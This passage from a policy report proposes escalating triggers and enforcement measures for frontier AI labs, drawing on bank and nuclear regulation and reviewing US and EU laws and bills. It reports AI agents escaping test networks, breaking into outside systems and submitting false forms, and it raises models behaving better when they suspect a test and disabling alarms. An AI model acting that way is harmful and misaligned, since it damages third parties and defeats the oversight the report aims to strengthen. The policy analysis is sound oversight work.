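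Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, gives the best defence of the draft. He calls it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but acknowledges that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive to use it responsibly. Anthropic has more reason than most to distrust the executive, but it also has an obvious commercial interest in limiting that power. Cimino says the bill would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could apparently repeat what it did in June without asking a judge, and Anthropic would have weakened the open procedure but not the secret one.

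### How bank regulators use capital ratios

American bank regulators have used fixed triggers for more than three decades. In the 1980s they let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and taxpayers lost about $124 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks by their capital, roughly the money that owners would lose before depositors lost any. The table shows one of several ratios that regulators check, except in the lowest category, where it shows a different one.

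| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of assets, weighted by risk | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must do more, such as ordering a sale of shares or new management |
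| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Most of these steps are compulsory. If a failed bank costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, an inspector general must also investigate why the regulator did not prevent the loss. Both rules make it harder for the regulator to excuse a delay in acting.

Bank regulation shows the weaknesses of using a single number to trigger intervention. In May 2008, a regulator let the Californian bank IndyMac backdate to March $18 million it had just received, which kept it in the top capital category on paper. The bank failed in July. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) that capital usually falls only after a bank's other problems are well advanced, and recommended adding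 earlier indicators. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top category shortly before it collapsed in March 2023.

AI labs have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio, but bank regulation is still worth copying in how the response grows stronger as a bank's condition worsens and becomes mandatory once its capital falls low enough. An early, mild response is also easier to use than the power to close a firm, which officials may be too afraid to use.

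### How the nuclear regulator treats repeated findings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a closer model for repeated failures. In 2000 it began grading reactors with a table called the action matrix. Inspectors give each problem a colour according to how much it raised the risk of an accident, whether or not one happened. Green findings are minor. For problems that could lead to a reactor accident, a white finding means the yearly chance of core damage rose by between one in a million and one in 100,000. Yellow means it rose by between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and red means it rose by more than that.

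The NRC adds these findings up. In simplified form, this is how the matrix stood in the early 2020s.

| Column | Typical record | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green findings only | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white findings in different areas of safety | An extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | Three white findings or one yellow in the same area | A wider inspection |
| 4 | Problems that persist or affect several areas, or one red finding | A very large inspection and formal commitments from the owner |
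| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not run |

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts reached column 4 in September 2015 after a series of equipment problems, none of which had hurt anyone, and stayed there until March 2019. A month after the downgrade, its owner announced that the plant would close, mainly because electricity prices were low, though the expense of correcting the problems also contributed.

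The matrix also failed badly once in its early years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. The plant's grades had shown no sign of the problem. Indicators work only if they measure the right thing, so the NRC also keeps the power to order a plant to shut down regardless of its grades.

Grading near misses by the danger they revealed suits AI labs, as does responding more strongly to small findings when they recur. Assigning the colour grades is difficult because nobody can calculate how an escaped agent affects the chance of an accident, as engineers have spent decades learning to do for a failed pump. For now, regulators would have to grade an incident by a cruder measure, such as the access the agent gained.

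### A trigger in three steps

The following version takes its escalating response from bank regulation and its attention to repeated failures from reactor regulation. The numbers are illustrative. A serious failure means a lab's model enters an outsider's system, or obtains an outsider's private data, without permission. An escape means a model in a test or training run reaches a network the lab meant to keep it off. Restarting a run after a repair counts as a claim by the lab that it has fixed the problem.

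| Step | Condition within 12 months | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One serious failure | The state may inspect the lab's logs |
| 2 | Any two of these: serious failures affecting three or more outsiders; more than 60 days to discover one; more than 7 days from discovery to telling the victim | The state must demand a plan to correct the cause within 30 days |
| 3 | Two escapes, each after a claimed fix | The state must stop that kind of run until an inspector confirms the repair, or publish its reasons for not doing so |

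The first response is mild because even careful labs have accidents. Suppose a careful lab has a serious failure every two years on average, a careless one has three a year, and the failures come at random. In any year, the careful lab has a 39% chance of at least one failure and about a 1% chance of three or more. The careless lab's chances are 95% and 58%. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of carelessness compared with three in a year.

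That reasoning holds only for labs of similar size. If the careful lab ran ten times as many agents, it would average five failures a year and have an 88% chance of at least three. Step 2 therefore applies only if a lab has a high failure count and was also slow to discover a failure or to tell the victim.

Applied to the public record of 2026, the steps give these results.

| Lab | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
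|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Met | Met: at least three outsiders affected, 29 days to tell Services Australia | Met on 20 September |
| Anthropic | Met | Met: three organisations affected, about three months to discover the earliest case | Not met |
| Google | Met, if the single press report is right | Unclear: three companies affected, no dates for discovery or notice | No known recurrence |
| Meta | Met, by its own account | Unclear | No known recurrence |
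| xAI | No known failure | No known failure | No known failure |

OpenAI reaches step 3 because of two escapes. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet a day after the company restarted tests that it had just repaired. On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions after the company had announced new controls. The further escape that led to Hugging Face does not count separately because no repair came in between. This result depends on treating every escape as a failure of the same barrier. If each software flaw counts as a different cause, OpenAI never reaches step 3, so the law would have to define in advance what counts as the same cause.

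### Where the trigger misfires

The steps would probably have come too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, and on 4 July found that the agents had taken over an internal service. Neither event met the definition of a serious failure, because neither involved an outsider's system. The takeover of the German wiki in the spring would have triggered step 1 and allowed an inspection before July, but only if OpenAI had known about it by then and told the state.

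A stricter version could require a lab to halt work if even one escape follows a repair. OpenAI would have met that condition on 8 July, three days before its agents entered Hugging Face, but the rule would have helped only if the company had noticed the escape at once. It would also stop a lab's work over any trivial leak after a repair. Requiring labs to report every successful escape, without halting work, would disrupt them less and would have given officials the May warning.

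Step 3 has the opposite problem. The September run triggers the harshest response, even though an alert sounded within 15 minutes and no harm is known, a great improvement on July. Because OpenAI paused training itself, a compulsory halt would have changed little at first, but it would have let an inspector rather than OpenAI decide when the repair was good enough to resume training.

Anthropic's place on step 2 is also questionable. It exceeded the 60-day limit because of a case it found by searching its old records, so the rule could discourage such searches. The state could ignore slow discovery for any failure that a lab finds in a voluntary search and reports within a week, which would move Anthropic down to step 1. But a permanent exemption would excuse poor monitoring, so the state might limit it to a lab's first such search. The inspection allowed at step 1 would help with Google,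 because officials could check whether its short list of failures reflected good controls.

The outcome depends too much on where the limits are set. If the deadline for telling a victim were 30 days instead of 7, OpenAI would have met both time limits after the Medicare breach, with at least five days to spare on discovery and one on notice. It would then stay on step 1 unless its silence about the wiki counted against it. Any lab could learn to time its notices to such a deadline, so officials would have to check whether notices were clustering just before it.

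The definitions do not cover some failures. In the visa application and false police tip cases, Anthropic's agents are not known to have entered any system unlawfully or taken private data. A legislature could extend the definitions to cover false submissions to public bodies, perhaps with a minimum number so that a single form would not trigger an inspection. Harm to chatbot users would need different measures, and lawsuits already put more pressure on labs over that harm.

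None of the three steps would stop a lab with no earlier failures from releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To guard against that, the state would need a capability trigger that applied to every lab before release, and the emergency power in case the test missed something.

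## Choosing the form of intervention and limiting its errors

Once a lab has met a trigger, officials have to decide how to intervene. In the bakery example, they could start by reading the service records and might end by appointing their own manager to run the business. The table lists eight measures for frontier labs, from mild to severe. The order is approximate because a very large fine can cost a lab more than a short halt to testing.

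| Measure | What the state does | Legal power in late 2026 | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Makes the lab hand over logs or report incidents | Subpoenas from state attorneys general and the FTC, California's reporting law, information requests from the European Commission | Suspected failures that outsiders cannot see |
| Outside audit | Has independent experts check the lab's controls | No federal requirement, though the Commission can evaluate a model itself | Slow detection, or controls that exist mainly on paper |
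| Civil fine | Takes money from the lab for breaking a rule | State laws with low limits, and the EU's AI Act | Late notice, missing reports, misleading statements |
| Monitor inside the firm | Places an independent person there who sees staff and systems and reports to the state | A settlement or court order, as with Meta's auditor | Repeated promises that the lab has not kept |
| Required fix before further testing | Bars one kind of test until an inspector confirms the repair | A court order | The same escape after a claimed repair |
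| Stop order | Suspends a model or a whole line of work | A court order, export controls on doubtful grounds, the Commission's power to restrict a model in the EU | A danger that continues while officials investigate |
| Licensing | Forbids training, testing or release without permission | None in the United States | Dangers where the first failure could be a catastrophe |
| Temporary state control | Puts an appointed manager in charge of part or all of the lab | No specific power | A lab that defies orders, or collapses while holding a dangerous model |

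The largest gap in American law is in the middle of the table. A state attorney general can demand a lab's documents, and the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. But no federal agency has clear power to make a lab prove that a repair works before the lab resumes testing. That measure best fits OpenAI's record in July. A court could order it, but only if someone sued and showed that the danger was continuing.

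State control of a lab would need a new statute. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. Congress has given bank regulators the authority to take over failing banks. A similar power might be useful if a lab went bankrupt while it held a dangerous model, because its creditors would want to sell the model to the highest bidder. Taking over a lab would be a poor response to break-ins, since officials would still need the lab's engineers to repair the controls.

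### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move to a harsher measure only when a milder one fails. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators should use it most. Warning letters, civil penalties and criminal charges come above it, and licence suspension and revocation are at the top. When a company corrects the problem, the regulator returns to milder measures.

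They argue that companies obey the law for different reasons. Some want to do the right thing, and harsh treatment from the start may make them resentful and secretive. Others obey the law only when breaking it would be worse for them. A regulator often cannot tell which kind it is dealing with, but it can find out by making a mild request and watching how the company responds.

Mild requests work better when harsher measures are available. Suppose an inspector asks a lab to make a $60 million repair and has a 50% chance of noticing if it doesn't. If the lab would then face only a $1 million fine and still have to make the repair, ignoring the request costs it $30.5 million on average, which is less than the repair, so it ignores the request. If the inspector would also halt testing, costing the lab another $200 million, ignoring the request costs about $130 million on average, so the lab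 makes the repair at once and the halt isn't needed.

Escalation depends on the lab believing that officials would use the harsher measure. They may be unable to close a company whose models hospitals and government departments use every day. A halt to one kind of test is a more believable threat, because officials could impose it without cutting off those users. Escalation also takes time, so officials still need the emergency power to start with one of the harshest measures when the possible harm is very large.

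### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 mostly operates at the base of the pyramid. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days
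- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

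The reporting duty leaves out most near misses. To count as a critical safety incident, an event must cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involve a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

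Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version that required outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that would have given a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

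The computing threshold leaves another gap because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. California encourages the company to report incidents involving those models but does not require it to. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

Enforcement has barely begun, and only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek fines under SB 53. In September 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and around the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to California's laws in general and does not name SB 53 as the basis. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving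 its AI models*, OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. Bonta might still use SB 53 if he finds that OpenAI broke its own published framework, since the law allows a fine for that even if the incident was not reportable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final version borrows some of California's key definitions but gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must report safety incidents to the department within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The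 legislature originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. Davis Polk notes that the new office will also enforce some provisions and can approve federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting.

### Whether compliance would excuse a lab in court

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. A lab that obeys a safety law may tell a jury that it did everything the state required, and regulation would weaken liability if juries accepted that defense. But a plaintiff can still argue that a careful company would have done more. SB 53 also states that its duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law, so a family suing over a chatbot does not lose a claim just because the lab published its framework on time.

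The danger that regulation will block lawsuits is greater when a federal agency approves a product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the same agency had approved the label. The medical device statute expressly overrode state requirements, but the drug statute did not. If Congress wants licensed labs to remain liable, it should say so in the licensing statute.

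The clauses on state law in federal bills therefore need close attention. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate negotiations over a bill that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act's co-sponsor Lori Trahan published a summary in November of a revision that would keep more protective state laws. These provisions would not necessarily block private suits for damages, but a loosely worded clause might.

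### Europe's larger powers and the research exemption

The European Commission has stronger powers than either state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. Article 55 of the AI Act mainly requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

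The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and had received their replies by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the replies.

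The companies' best defence may be that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the law therefore does not cover a break-in during an internal test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules do not apply during the test itself, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

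Both readings have some support. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, which suggests that what happens before release matters. On the other hand, OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, and an escape is not the same as putting a model on sale. The Commission may have a stronger case for one of the models. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face used both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The American government had reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release three days before the break-in began. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, an exemption for models not yet on the market would be hard to apply to it.

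A new law could avoid the dispute by covering any event in which a model reaches a system outside the lab, whether or not the model is on sale. The Commission also cannot make a company in San Francisco stop a test, though it can keep the company's model off the European market.

### Testing before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Any company that released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

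The bill contains no pass mark, so a lab that took part, supplied what the department wanted and got a terrible result could still release its model. That makes the programme milder than it first appears, and closer to an audit than a licence. Within 360 days, though, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. It would also study options such as nationalisation for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely.

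The programme would be better suited to models that could help someone build a weapon than to break-ins. The bill defines release as giving outsiders access, so OpenAI's July test would not have counted as a release. But a lab would have to join the programme once it took steps to train a large model, so federal testers might see what an agent could do before the lab ran its own dangerous test.

One objection to all such testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Carmakers have deliberately created the same problem for regulators. Volkswagen wrote software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test, which researchers exposed by measuring cars' emissions on the road.

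Inspectors can examine the records of a model's ordinary work. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also calls for blind evaluations where feasible. Neither method fully solves the problem that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. A good test result therefore deserves less weight than a bad one, because a model that breaks out during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

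Officials may also lack the expertise to judge the results. Labs can pay engineers far more than a government can, and Anthropic disputed the technical case for the June order. But checking whether a repaired barrier holds takes much less expertise than designing one or predicting what next year's models will do. Governments can also hire outsiders. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess the labs. If officials publish the technical reasons for an order, other experts can point out a mistake early.

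### A federal power to shut models down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers the harsher measures. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. Orders would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from slowing a model down or disabling one ability to suspending the model or shutting it off.

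The conditions are much easier to meet than California's. Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would be enough. A model that sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from a monitoring system would also be enough, even if it harmed nobody.

But the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. OpenAI would have a good reply, because the bill does not define other structured testing. Lieu could fix this by stating in the bill that a test ends when a model reaches an outsider's system. The bill also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million from the technology in question, which may exclude an unreleased model.

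A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider its order, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, and Congress would receive a report. These safeguards would be stronger if the order had an expiry date. Without one, a mistaken shutdown could last four months if the court took that long to rule. Adding the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would force officials to justify a longer order.

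Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the government would be very unlikely to use a kill-switch power in time to stop an intrusion and more likely to misuse it. He is probably right about speed for break-ins that last a few days, since OpenAI noticed the one at Hugging Face only after it was over. The power would be more useful against a persistent danger, such as a released model that keeps helping people with attacks.

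### Senator Cantwell's framework and the chances in Congress

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader plan on 7 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released a model. Labs would have to report when they lost control of agents, and the standards would cover agents that escape from secure tests. Her plan therefore deals with the 2026 break-ins more directly than SB 53 or Lieu's bill.

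The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles rather than a bill, so it leaves out important details. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the framework's reliance on NIST because NIST standards are usually voluntary. But if a lab had to pass audits before release, those standards would become compulsory in practice, and the framework doesn't specify what would happen to a lab that failed.

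None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory federal testing before release | In committee since September 2025, no vote by the following September despite the sponsors' appeal to Senate leaders |
| Lieu's bill | Orders to slow down or stop a model | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
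| Cantwell's framework | Federal standards, with audits before release | Principles only |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | Proof of reasonable precautions, with government auditors | Negotiations reported in September |

Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* noted in the summer that the current Congress had passed only one AI law, on deepfakes and intimate images. Lieu wants his bill passed before the session ends in early January. He will then join the leadership of a Democratic House, and Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. But President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters.

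### The maximum fines in days of revenue

A fine that would ruin a small company may not deter a frontier lab. The table is based on a hypothetical lab with sales of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Days of the lab's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.007 (about 10 minutes) |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.007 (about 10 minutes) |
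| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.02 (about half an hour) |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover, here $1.5 billion | 11 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No maximum, at least $1 million for each day | At least 0.007 for each day |
| Lieu's bill, ordinary violation | $2 million for each day | 0.015 for each day (about 20 minutes) |
| Lieu's bill, defying an emergency order | $20 million for each day | 0.15 for each day (about 3.5 hours) |

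Only the European fine is larger than the $60 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example. Ignoring delay, a 4% chance of the full fine would be enough to make the lab take the precaution. Under SB 53, even a lab that was certain to be fined would have to expect 60 separate violations before the precaution was worth its cost. The fixed amounts are also a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer that sells $500 million a year, $1 million is nearly three-quarters of a day's revenue.

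Even the $20 million daily fine might not make a lab obey a shutdown order. If one model brought in half the lab's sales, switching it off would cost about $68 million a day, so paying the fine would be cheaper. A court would have to enforce the order, since executives who disobey a judge risk punishment for contempt. Lieu's bill lets the department refer a violation to the attorney general, who can sue.

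Small fines can still get labs to file reports, because reports are cheap to write. But such fines do little to make labs buy expensive precautions. For that, officials need fines set as a percentage of turnover or the power to halt the activity.

Thierer shares Weil's worry that companies will do no more than a rule requires, and calls the result a "false baseline of safety". That could easily happen if a rule replaced liability, but it is less likely if victims can still sue.

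### Licences, incumbents and China

A licence is the only measure in the first table that requires every lab to get the state's approval before acting. It suits an ability that no lab should release carelessly even once, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. It is poorly suited to dealing with break-ins because, like a capability trigger, it treats careful and careless labs alike.

Licensing could also help the largest labs keep competitors out. Suppose the tests and paperwork cost $30 million a year. That is 0.06% of sales for the lab with $50 billion in annual sales and 6% for one with $500 million, so the larger lab might welcome the requirement. Companies can also gain influence over how officials apply the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of approving the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the agency's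 staff did.

A legislature can reduce both dangers by exempting companies below a size and capability threshold, having the state rather than the lab choose the evaluator, and making officials publish their reasons for granting or refusing each licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations and the right to sue if it failed to enforce the law. An AI regulator could not share everything with these groups, because some details about weapons or security would be confidential. None of these safeguards would remove the risk of capture, but letting the labs write and judge their own standards gives them even more influence.

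Opponents also fear losing ground to China. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning against smothering American innovation and a post by Trump saying that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Reason magazine cites commercial drones as an industry harmed by years of approvals and paperwork. Cheap Chinese manufacturing also hurt American drone makers, but slow approvals would do real harm in AI, where models improve every few months.

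How far a measure sets the United States back depends on what it stops and for how long. If Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated, halting one kind of test at one lab for a month would hardly affect the country's position. A licensing system that held up every American lab for a year could affect it a great deal, so a licensing law should set a deadline for each decision. Trump's description of China is also too simple, since Beijing has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, although these largely concern political content. Cantwell proposes a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, which could help if a system escaped in either country.

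### One lab from first finding to release

Suppose Congress has adopted the three-step trigger from the previous section and authorized each measure up to a halt in testing. The following example describes a year at a hypothetical lab under these rules.

| Date | Event | Response | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A test agent enters a hosting company's servers. The lab finds out on 11 March and tells the company on 24 March | Step 1: inspectors read the test logs | Inspectors see only that line of testing and must protect trade secrets |
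| 20 April | The logs show that the agent also entered two other companies' systems | Step 2: the lab has 30 days to produce a plan, and pays a fine for notifying the hosting company late | The lab can reply before the state publishes its finding |
| 9 June | The lab has repaired the barrier and restarted, and an agent gets out again | A monitor joins the lab | The monitor's term ends after six months unless the state gives new reasons |
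| 2 August | The lab has made a second repair and restarted, and an agent escapes once more | Step 3: the lab must halt that kind of test until an inspector confirms a repair | The lab gets a hearing within a week, and the order expires after 45 days unless officials renew it |
| 10 September | The third repair passes inspection | Testing resumes, and the monitor stays for another six months | The inspector publishes the criteria and the result |
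| 10 March | No further escape has occurred | The monitor leaves | Supervision ends without the lab having to apply |

At the August hearing, the state wants to halt all the lab's tests of agents. The lab shows that most of these tests run on a separate network from which nothing has escaped. The judge upholds the order but limits it to tests in which agents have hacking tools. As a result, the lab loses a week of its other work because of the officials' mistake about the network, instead of more than a month.

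To decide whether the third repair is good enough, the inspector has the lab run 300,000 automated tests that give agents a strong reason to escape, and no agent escapes. Under a standard statistical rule, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The escape rate is therefore probably below one in 100,000. If the lab runs a million such tests a year, that could still allow as many as ten escapes.

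She also checks the automatic stop, because OpenAI's failed in September 2026. She sets off 300 false alarms, and the stop works every time, so it probably fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the two barriers fail independently, the lab should expect at most about one uncontrolled escape in ten years. They may not, because an agent that can get out might also disable the alarm. Agents may also have recognised the inspection and behaved better than usual. The monitor stays for another six months to watch ordinary tests that neither the lab nor the inspector has staged.

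If an agent had escaped during those months, the state would have halted the tests again at once instead of going back to reading logs, since the lab had already had three chances to repair the barrier. If the lab had ignored the August order, officials would have gone to court to enforce it.

Throughout the year, the hosting company keeps its right to sue for $400,000 in repairs. The lab cannot use the inspector's approval in September as a defence to a break-in in March. The company also learns from the published finding how the agent got in and when staff noticed, which might otherwise have taken years of discovery.
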